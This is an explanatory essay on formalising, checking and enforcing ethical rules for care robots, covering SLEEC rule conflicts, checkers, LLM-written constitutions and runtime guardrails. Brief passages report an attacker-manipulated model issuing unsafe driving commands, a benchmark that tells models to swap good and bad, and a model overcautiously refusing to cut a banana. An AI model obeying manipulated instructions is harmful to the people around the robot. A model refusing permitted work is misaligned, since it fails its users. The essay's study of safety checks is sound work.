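| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent | "Open the curtains unless the user is underdressed", which does not forbid opening them when she is |
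| Over-restriction | The robot cannot do part of its job without breaking a rule | "Call support within 10 minutes of a fall" and "Leave within 15 minutes of calling", when the robot is supposed to stay for 30 |

Software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To test for the other two faults, it also needs people to list the behaviour to prevent, which Feng and colleagues call "concerns", and the robot's purposes.

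Redundancy is the least serious fault, and a team may want to keep a redundant rule. For example, if the 30-minute limit is a legal duty, deleting it would be risky because someone might later relax the 20-minute limit to 40 without realising that the law allows only 30.

### The fall and the smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the process with ALMI, the robot that helps a user with mild impairments to cook pasta. It can also detect that someone is lying on the floor, and call for emergency support. Two of its rules are:

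- When the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call for help within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. The ban in the second rule is there to respect the user's autonomy, since a person who has slipped and feels fine may not want an ambulance. Suppose that she falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and that the smoke alarm sounds one minute later:

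| Minutes after the fall | What happens | May the robot call? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and refuses help | No, until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | It must call by minute 3, but the ban continues |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire call arrives | No |
| 4 | The ban ends | Yes, but the deadline has passed |

Whatever the robot does, it breaks a rule. The same is true of any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall, because the time allowed for the fire call then runs out before the ban does. (The ban lasts four minutes in the paper's table of rules, which this timeline follows, but three minutes in its prose.)

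If the alarm sounds at minute three, the rules don't conflict, because the robot can wait until minute four and still call before minute five. But they require the robot to wait a minute in a smoky flat because the user said earlier that she was all right.

### Choosing a repair

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The robot can then always make the fire call in time if the alarm sounds after the fall. But at least two other changes would also remove this conflict:

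| Repair | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The ban on calling lasts one minute | A refusal counts for only a minute, even when there is no fire |
| The robot has five minutes to call after a smoke alarm | Help arrives later in every fire |
| A smoke alarm ends the ban | A refusal does not count during a fire |

All three resolve the conflict equally well. Few people would choose the second. The first affects every user who falls and refuses help, since after a minute the robot is allowed to call an ambulance against her wishes. The third keeps her refusal in force for the full four minutes unless there is a fire, which may also endanger other people in the building. The third is probably the best, but somebody has to make that judgement, and an engineer who only wants the error message to disappear has no reason to prefer it.

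The one-minute ban also leaves a conflict, by Feng and colleagues' definition. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds first and the robot still has not made the fire call 90 seconds later, when the user falls and refuses help. The robot then has 30 seconds left to make the call but is under a one-minute ban. A robot that always called at the first permitted moment would never get into this position, but the rule does not require it to.

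Adding "unless there is smoke" to the fall rule would not cover an alarm that sounds a minute after the fall, because in Getir Yaman and colleagues' semantics the robot checks an "unless" clause only when the trigger occurs. The team would have to rank the fire rule above the fall rule or find some other way for the alarm to end the ban.

Calinescu and colleagues describe the robot in operation as giving the smoke alarm priority, but their repaired rule contains no exception for the alarm. If the alarm sounded 20 seconds after the fall and the robot called immediately, the robot would follow their description but break the rule. Most people would say it had behaved well, which suggests that the team should correct the rule.

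This conflict comes from two values that are sometimes incompatible, unlike conflicts caused by drafting mistakes. Townsend and colleagues, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, treat conflicts between values as a normal part of reconciling human values.

People can repair rules more easily if they can see which values are at stake. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict in a system that monitors patients. A patient restricts her consent to tracking while the system is monitoring her vital signs outdoors. The system would ignore that restriction if it continued, but would fail to monitor her health if it stopped. The paper's method links every rule to the values and trade-offs that people discussed when they wrote it, so whoever repairs the rules can see what each one was meant to protect.

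### The user who cannot answer

The fall rule's second fault is over-restriction. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the rule bars the robot from calling for help during the first four minutes, when she may need it most, even though getting help for an unresponsive person is one of the robot's purposes. After four minutes, the robot may call, but no rule requires it to.

The fault comes from the choice of proxy. The principle was to respect a refusal, and the formal rule replaced refusal with a lack of assent. A user can say yes, say no or say nothing, but the robot's measure of assent has only two values. Calinescu and colleagues' repair adds a new measure, whether the user is responsive:

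| The user's answer | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Call within four minutes | Call within four minutes |
| No | Do not call for four minutes | Do not call for one minute |
| No answer | Do not call for four minutes | Call within four minutes |

The team must return to the first stage after adding the new measure, because the robot needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned perception system to check for a response.

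The language treats a measure as something the robot can read instantly, but a person on the floor may take ten seconds to answer. The rule's authors therefore also have to decide how long the robot should wait before it counts silence as no answer. A short wait will bring ambulances to people who were catching their breath, while a long one will delay help for people who are unconscious. A deaf user may not hear the question at all, so the robot would need another way of asking her.

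### How the checkers work

One checker, by Getir Yaman and colleagues, compares pairs of rules. Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger and then restricts what can happen next. Time moves forward in steps, called "tocks" in their notation. A deadline limits the number of steps, and when they run out, time cannot move on until the robot has acted. A ban lets time pass but blocks the action.

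The conflict between the fall rule and the fire rule appears when both processes run together. Suppose each step is a minute. At minute three, the fire rule stops time from advancing until the robot calls, but the fall rule stops the robot from calling until more time has passed, so the program is stuck. The software reports the sequence of events that led to this point.

The other checker, which Feng and colleagues built, tests the whole set of rules at once. It translates them into logic and asks whether any course of events satisfies a list of conditions, a question known as satisfiability. Four of the faults in the earlier table become questions of this form:

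| Fault | Is there a course of events in which... | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every case | the robot obeys every rule and this rule applies? | No |
| Redundancy | the robot obeys all the other rules but breaks this one? | No |
| Over-restriction | the robot obeys every rule and achieves this purpose? | No |
| Insufficiency | the robot obeys every rule and this concern comes true? | Yes |

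If the answer is yes, the software can show the course of events as an example. If the answer is no, a proof establishes that no such course of events exists, and the software uses it to highlight the parts of the rules that are responsible.

Checking all the rules together can reveal faults that comparing them in pairs would miss. For example, the curtain rule is redundant because it follows from the rule about signalling combined with the rule about opening after a signal, though not from either of them alone.

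Conflicts that arise only in some situations are harder to find, because the software has to search for a history after which every possible future breaks a rule. As a shortcut, Feng and colleagues search for a duty whose whole time window falls under one or more bans, as happens with the fire call. The conflicts they find this way are real, but they acknowledge that the search does not cover "transitive" conflicts, in which no duty is directly blocked. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that the rules are free of this fault than that they are free of the others.

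*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends repairing conflicts first, then insufficiency and over-restriction, and redundancy last. If a rule conflicts with another whenever its trigger occurs, the robot cannot obey all its rules in any course of events that includes the trigger. Every other rule with the same trigger will then look redundant, so a team that began with redundancies might delete rules it needs. The team should also rerun all the checks after each repair, since the repair may have caused a new fault.

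Troquard and colleagues' translation into classical logic makes it simpler to test, with standard software, whether a set of rules is consistent. But their formulas don't include times, so they cannot distinguish an alarm one minute after a fall from one ten minutes after it. Only the earlier alarm causes a problem here.

### What checking found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on rules for nine systems, including ALMI, a drone that detects tree diseases, a system that monitors drivers' attention and the dressing robot. Working in small teams, an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system. They met to review the rules by hand before anyone used the checker.

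The software took less than a minute per system on a laptop. The people who had written the rules then went through its reports and decided which faults were real. They confirmed 20 conflicts that arise in particular situations, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. They dismissed another six reports of insufficiency, because the concerns behind them were too general. (The confirmed faults add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62.)

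The conflicts are the most impressive result, because careful people had missed them when reading the rules. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of at least 20 facts about the surroundings. Software is much better than people at searching that many combinations.

The 38 cases of insufficiency depended more on people, because the software could test only concerns that somebody had listed, and its reports led to long discussions. The teams debated, for example, whether a system should let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health, which a doctor might consider dangerous but a patient might consider a right. The software can show that the rules permit this, but people have to decide whether the rules should permit it.

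Of the repairs, 60% added a rule, 23% refined an existing one, and the rest deleted or merged rules. Checking therefore tends to make a set of rules longer, which gives the team more combinations to check next time.

All eight people who judged the faults co-authored the paper, though they had no part in developing the checker. Nobody knows how many faults the checker missed, and the study had no comparison group. The study is good evidence that software finds real faults after a manual review, but it does not show that the repaired rules led any robot to behave better.

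### What the software does not know about words

The names in the rules are labels without meaning to the checker. Suppose that when the battery is low, one rule makes the robot mute its notifications and another makes it send the user a warning. A person can see that a muted robot cannot deliver a warning, but the checker finds no conflict because it treats the two actions as unrelated labels.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* uses a language model to supply such connections. Given the names of everything the robot can sense or do, the model suggests which pairs exclude each other, which always go together and which must happen in order. Another program removes suggestions that contradict one another, and people judge the rest.

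On the same nine systems, the model made 103 suggestions. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist voted on them, and a majority accepted 53. With these added, the checker found 13 new faults: 7 redundancies and 6 rules that conflicted every time they applied. Feng and colleagues' software had proved that the same rules contained no conflicts of that kind, and the proof was correct as long as the labels were unrelated.

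The experiment used GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer bad suggestions. People would still need to review the suggestions, because a false connection can produce a false conflict, and the team might then weaken a good rule to resolve the conflict.

The same work shows that checking rules by hand soon stops being enough. A lawyer and a doctor followed a structured procedure to write 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia, and checked them without software. The set still contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for a phone app for lung patients without using the procedure, and their set had no conflicts or redundancies. This is partly because 57 rules make 1,596 pairs, while 19 make only 171. The shorter set also covered less of what its system could do.

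The two pairs then swapped systems and used both the procedure and the checker. They finished with 28 and 26 rules and resolved every fault the software found within three rounds of repairs. This took at least twice as long as the lawyer and the doctor had spent on their unchecked rules. With only two people in each group and two different systems, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the people. The extra time still matters to a team planning its work.

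### Explaining a fault to the people who can fix it

Authors can repair a rule only if they understand what is wrong with it, but a checker's raw output is hard to read. For two conflicting rules about a fall, it may consist of the event "DetectUserFallen", two readings of the emergency level and a row of "tocks", which mark the passing of time. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes complaints from eight people who used an early version of Feng and colleagues' checker, whose reports listed every sensor reading at every moment, although only a few mattered.

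The new version shows only the readings that the conflicting rules mention, which in ALMI's case cut the list from 15 to 3. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions, and all four resolved faults faster with the new one. Some of the gain came from a better editor that completed words. The reports on insufficiency improved less. They now pointed to rules that might need changing, but when there were more than about four, people again had to read through nearly everything.

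Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a language model to describe in ordinary language a situation in which the rules conflict, and to suggest two repairs with reasons. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair four faults. With the model's help, both groups repaired all four, one of them in half the time. Without it, on a different set of rules, each repaired two. Both groups used the model first, so practice should have helped them more when they worked without it, which makes the result somewhat stronger. They had some trouble with the syntax of the suggested rules.

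The study measured whether the faults disappeared, not whether the new rules were good, and the fall and smoke rules show that a repair can remove a fault and still leave a poor rule. A tired group with a few minutes left may accept the first suggestion that satisfies the checker. It would be safer to have the model describe what each repair would change for the user, such as that her refusal will now count for one minute instead of four, and to ask the group to choose before showing them any formal text.

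Any repair to a formal rule must also be made in the everyday version. Otherwise, care home staff will still believe that a refusal counts for four minutes. The University of Toronto's *AutoCar* page, part of a public collection of the rules from Feng and colleagues' study, lists the rules for a self-driving car in plain English and marks in blue the ones that changed after checking. It also records the expertise of the people behind each rule, so later readers know whom to ask about it.

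### Faults that no checker reports

As the validation argument predicts, a set of rules can pass every test and still be wrong. The lists of concerns and purposes can be wrong too. For example, Feng and colleagues twice use the statement that a user asks for the curtains to be opened while she is not underdressed. In one place they treat it as a privacy concern that the rules fail to prevent, and in the other as desirable behaviour that the rules rightly allow. The calculation works equally well both times, so only a reader who knows what curtains are for can tell that the privacy label is a mistake.

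The software also cannot test for a concern that nobody has listed. Suppose a user falls, hits her head, and tells the robot in a slurred voice to leave her alone. She is responsive and does not assent, so the repaired fall rule bars the call for a minute and never requires it. A nurse would suspect concussion and call a doctor. The rules will pass the check until someone adds "the robot leaves a confused person without help" to the list of concerns, and the checker can then show that the rules allow it.

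Calinescu and colleagues list deciding when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem, and they call for agreed criteria for when to stop. One practical approach is to have people who did not write the rules list the concerns. Night staff, paramedics and relatives of people who have fallen would probably think of the head injury sooner than people who had spent a month wording the rule.

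## Running the rules on a robot: formal models and plain language

Once a team has repaired its rules, the robot has to apply them to whatever its sensors detect, often several times a second. Engineers have two main ways to do this. They can run a formal model of the rules beside the robot's own program and let the model override the program, or they can give the rules in ordinary words to a language model that plans or checks what the robot does. The second way skips the translation into logic, so a team could reasonably ask whether it still needs a formal version.

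### A formal model beside the robot's program

The rehabilitation robot with the ambiguous exercise rule works in the first way. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis and colleagues give it nine rules, which cover training sessions, meals, requests for food between meals and requests for a patient's data. The system runs in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A room at 26°C or above, for instance, counts as "too warm".
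2. When a condition changes, the software runs the formal model for one step and gets back a list of obligations, such as closing the door.
3. Another program turns each obligation into tasks, and the robot carries them out ahead of whatever it had planned.

When no rule applies, the robot's own program carries on undisturbed.

To test the system, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions, together with the obligations each one should produce. The system produced the right obligations every time. The answer reached the robot in 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The formal model took less than 2 milliseconds, and the surrounding software and the network took the rest. Doubling the number of clauses in the rules roughly quadruples the time the model needs, but it took only about 15 milliseconds to process a set about as large as the self-driving car's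 39 rules, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle for a care robot.

These tests used a small wheeled robot with simulated senses, so they skipped the hard step of recognising that a patient is in pain. A trial on ARI, a real humanoid robot, covered only the exercise rule and omitted its one-minute wait because the prototype could not yet handle time limits. The trial shows that the parts can work together, but not how well nine rules would work with patients.

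A robot can also score perfectly while following a bad rule, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. One of the nine rules looks faulty as printed. Under this rule, if a patient who likes privacy is ready to train but the room is too warm, the robot asks whether it may keep the door open, unless it has not asked, in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, this means that a robot that has not yet asked never will, so the session never starts. The exception was presumably meant for a robot that has already asked, but a test that took its expected answers from the printed rule would count doing nothing as correct.

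De Sanctis and colleagues also interviewed four experts one at a time, revising the rules as they went. The experts disagreed about a rule that lets the robot share a patient's data on request, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. The rule's authors had linked this exception to the patient's autonomy. One expert objected that it reflects a legal requirement. Two others thought it did protect autonomy, but the authors sided with the first. The robot behaves the same either way, but the reason affects who may change the rule later. Patients could waive a protection that exists only for their own sake, but the clinic would still have to meet a legal requirement even if they didn't mind.

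All four experts were researchers in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. Their approval is some evidence that the rules are well made, but patients and nurses might have objected to different things.

### Rules in words

In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. (Asimov's fictional robots must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority.) In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind put a list of rules in English, which they call a constitution, at the start of a language model's instructions and ask the model whether a proposed action would violate them.

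Models wrote most of the rules. Starting from an ordinary picture of a home or office, a language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it to the picture. The language model then generates a job for the robot, lists good and bad instructions, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program builds a constitution by going through a long list of these rules and adding each one only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.

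Models can also amend the rules by generating a case where a rule fails, rewriting the rule to handle it, and repeating the process. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans might stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

Each question in the ASIMOV benchmark, which comes from the same project, describes a situation and an instruction, and the model must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. The situations come from the altered pictures, American hospitals' injury reports and science fiction. The score is the share of answers that match people's. In a second version of the test, Sermanet and colleagues told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. They wanted to measure the effect of the written rules when the model's own values don't help.

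| Rules given to the model | Ordinary test | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 after ten rounds | 85.7% | 76.9% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Averaged over both tests, the last constitution scored 84.3%, against 58.6% for no constitution. Most of that gap comes from the second test, in which the model without a constitution had instructions to answer wrongly and no rules against following them. In the ordinary test, the gain is about four percentage points. Even there, the two tasks differed, because the model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a given rule. The last constitution was also the best of 339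 on these questions, so part of its lead may be luck.

Automatic amendment improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse on both tests. It also makes constitutions very long. The winning one has about 298,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution and have the final say, but few care home committees would read all of this one. A constitution with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a much better trade-off.

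In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because of a rule to protect fragile items, and to cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues attribute the banana objection to a lack of common sense. They do not count the egg objection as a failure, since people disagree about using animals for food.

Later tests come closer to a robot's actual work. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and a written limit for a particular robot body, such as lifting nothing over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models of the time broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The rule was in plain words, but the models had to work out from the picture which objects it covered. A formal rule about weight would have the same problem,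 because the system would still have to estimate the weight. Training one model on 200 more examples brought its violation rate below that of every major model tested, so this weakness is probably not permanent.

Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest ASIMOV benchmark, in July 2026. It measures whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that their newest model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear.

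Other recent results are more mixed. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a test of six current models with four unsafe instructions. Four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, but their failure to refuse every time is concerning.

### Contradictions in written rules

AI companies also govern chatbots with written documents, whose faults a robot's constitution could share. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a change will halve the company's computing costs. They put the requests to twelve models and looked for disagreement, reasoning that models trained on an unclear document will settle the unclear cases differently.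 More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published document. All five violated it in 0.7% of the cases where they largely agreed, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them, and the researchers did find principles that contradict each other.

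Three models judged whether each answer complied, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models being judged. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. By the study's measure, about 48% agreement would be expected by chance, so their agreement was only 42% of the way from chance to full agreement. Many of their disagreements were about what the document meant.

The percentages come from 2025 chatbots given deliberately awkward requests, so they don't indicate how often a care robot would go wrong. A team could still use this method by giving its everyday rules and a few hundred situations to several language models, then taking the situations the models disagree on to residents and carers. This would be useful even if the robot itself will run on formal rules.

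### What each way gains and loses

Plain-language rules handle unforeseen cases better. A robot that reads a resident's letters aloud to visitors breaks none of the nine rehabilitation rules. De Sanctis and colleagues count a moment when no rule applies as ethically acceptable, but only by assuming that the rules are complete, which their software cannot test. A language model with a general instruction to respect privacy would probably identify the problem with reading out the letters, though the same freedom to interpret led a model to protect a banana.

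The formal model is more predictable because it always returns the same obligations under the same conditions, and an engineer can find the line responsible for them. A language model may change its answer when someone rephrases the request or its supplier installs a new version, even if the constitution stays the same. The language model can cite a rule when it refuses a request, and a nurse can then dispute that rule. But the model generates the citation the same way it generates its other text, and the cited rule may not be the real cause of the refusal.

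Formal rules also make proof possible, at least for what happens after the sensors have produced their readings. A checker can go through every combination of conditions, whereas a team can only sample a language model's behaviour. If the model handles *n* independent situations without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, in situations typical of those the robot will meet. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* appropriately cautions that the feature that stops a robot when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

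A clinic manager can amend plain-language rules in a minute by adding a sentence. Finding out what else that sentence changes is difficult, as the amendments to Asimov's laws illustrate. A formal amendment needs a programmer, but the team can list exactly which cases it affects.

### Turning words into logic while the robot works

Some systems combine plain-language rules with formal logic. The system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) uses a language model to turn written safety rules into formulas that suit the robot's surroundings. The formulas are in linear temporal logic, which describes what must be true over time, and software checks the robot's plan against them before the robot acts.

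Suppose the written rule is that the robot must not expose an undressed user to people outside. In a room with a glass door as well as curtains, the language model might write:

□(¬*d* → ¬*curtains*) ∧ □(¬*d* → ¬*door*)

Here □ means "at every moment", *d* again means that the user is dressed, and the other two terms mean opening the curtains and opening the door's blind. A plan to raise the blind and water the plants then fails the check, even though the people who wrote the rule never thought about glass doors. The translation is the weak point, because nobody reads it before it takes effect. The formula above has no exception for a highly distressed user, and the software would enforce it just as strictly.

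There is fair evidence that a robot needs a check that can block its actions, as well as good instructions. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compares several ways of using a language model to direct a crew of robots. Giving the model a list of the robots' skills raised the share of its steps that matched a real skill from 51% to 96%. But the versions without a blocking check still sent out faulty steps 23% of the time and blocked none of eight deliberate faults. With the check, the system sent out no faulty steps and blocked all eight deliberate faults. These faults were practical rather than moral, and eight is a small sample.

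Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, gave the same safety policy to a robot's planner and to three checkpoints that the robot's actions must pass. Every planner they tried became safer. In tests with a physical robot, four planners scored zero on their measure of harm, but these tests covered only 13 tasks. Google DeepMind also goes beyond plain-language rules, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including separate low-level systems that prevent collisions.

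A language model can sometimes do the check instead of formal logic. Sermanet and colleagues had a second language model review driving commands from a model that an attacker had manipulated. In the best set-ups, the second model caught every unsafe command. One of those set-ups had no constitution, and the test covered only seven driving situations.

A formal version is probably worth the effort when a breach would be serious, the robot can measure the relevant conditions, and the team needs to know what happens in every combination of them. The curtain rule and the rule about calling for help after a fall both meet these criteria. A formula would add little to "speak to residents respectfully", because the whole difficulty is deciding what counts as respectful.

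### Which version prevails, and who may change it

While the robot is running, it follows the version of the rules it contains, whatever people have agreed. Authority, the third meaning of "first", matters afterwards, when people decide whether the robot misbehaved and which text to correct.

The argument from legitimacy implies that the everyday rule should usually take precedence over the code. In the training-room example, the English rule uses the phrase "too warm" where the code uses 26°C. If a patient with a fever is sweating at 24°C, the robot has followed its code but broken the rule, so the clinic should change the code, perhaps by letting patients tell the robot that they are hot. It would be unfair to blame the engineer if the clinic had approved the number. Teams can prevent many such disputes by putting the numbers in the everyday text, so that the same people approve both.

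When a robot works directly from rules written in plain language, there is no formula that could conflict with the wording. People can still disagree with the model's interpretation, and someone needs the power to overrule it. In a hybrid system that writes formulas as it runs, only the wording can have authority, because nobody has approved the formulas.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' design, specialists write and revise the rules, while an administrator configures the system and watches its records. They can replace the formal model while the robot is running. This is convenient, but it also lets anyone with access change the robot's ethics within a few hours. Calinescu and colleagues ask for "controlled adaptation" when rules change, which should at least include a record of who changed what.

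A sensible division would let a patient change rules that protect only her, such as whether the door stays shut while she trains. Changing rules that affect other people would need the agreement of staff and patients, and nobody at the clinic could waive a legal duty. Each site also needs some control over its rules. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to work close to people. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, makes a related criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic, arguing that testing a model does not establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site.

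To change a rule safely, the team also has to find the code that implements it. De Sanctis and colleagues number their rules, so the exercise rule, S2, appears in the code as "Rule2", and a table links each exception to the principles behind it. One number per rule is not quite enough when a rule has three exceptions, each with its own conditions. Numbering the exceptions too would let the team trace a nurse's complaint about one phrase directly to the line of code that implements that phrase.

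### Amending the mealtime rule

The rehabilitation robot's mealtime rule, S5, could do with an amendment. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds her, with three exceptions:

- If she is asleep, it wakes her gently, and alerts a nurse if this has not happened within five minutes.
- If she is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it does not wake her and informs a nurse.
- If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse.

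In the pattern that De Sanctis and colleagues use for their code, a later exception applies only when the earlier ones hold too. The robot would therefore alert a nurse about low blood sugar only if the patient was also in REM sleep. If the patient was awake, it would just remind her to eat, although a nurse would expect the last exception to cover every patient at risk.

Suppose a nurse notices this in the robot's records. She, her colleagues and some patients agree on a new sentence: "If a patient who is not ready to eat is at risk of low blood sugar, alert a nurse at once, whether she is awake or asleep." A programmer labels it S5.3, because it replaces the third exception, and drafts a table of cases. In the first draft, the robot alerts a nurse about a patient who is awake and at risk but no longer reminds her to eat. The staff spot this and ask for the reminder back. The final table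 is:

| Patient | At risk? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | No | Remind her | Remind her |
| Awake | Yes | Remind her | Remind her and alert a nurse |
| Asleep, not in REM | No | Wake her gently | Wake her gently |
| Asleep, not in REM | Yes | Wake her gently | Alert a nurse |
| In REM sleep | No | Let her sleep, inform a nurse | Let her sleep, inform a nurse |
| In REM sleep | Yes | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |

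The amendment changes two of the six cases. With *late* for a patient who is not ready at mealtime, the new formula is:

(*late* ∧ *risk* → *alert*) ∧ (*late* ∧ ¬*asleep* → *remind*) ∧ (*late* ∧ *asleep* ∧ ¬*REM* ∧ ¬*risk* → *wake*) ∧ (*late* ∧ *asleep* ∧ *REM* ∧ ¬*risk* → *let sleep* ∧ *inform*)

The first part is labelled S5.3. The programmer records beside it the old and new sentences, the reason for the change, the date and the people who approved it. The team reruns the checks for conflicts with other rules. It takes the expected answers for its tests from the table, not from the formula, so that the tests can catch a mistake in the translation. It installs the new model between meals, when the robot is not in the middle of waking someone, and adds the new sentence to the copy of the rules that staff and patients read.

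A robot that reads its rules in plain language would need only the new sentence. But the team could not tell from the text which cases had changed. It would have to retest the language model on all six situations, several times each and in different words. It would also have to test many other situations, to check that the robot had not started calling a nurse for everyone who was late for lunch.
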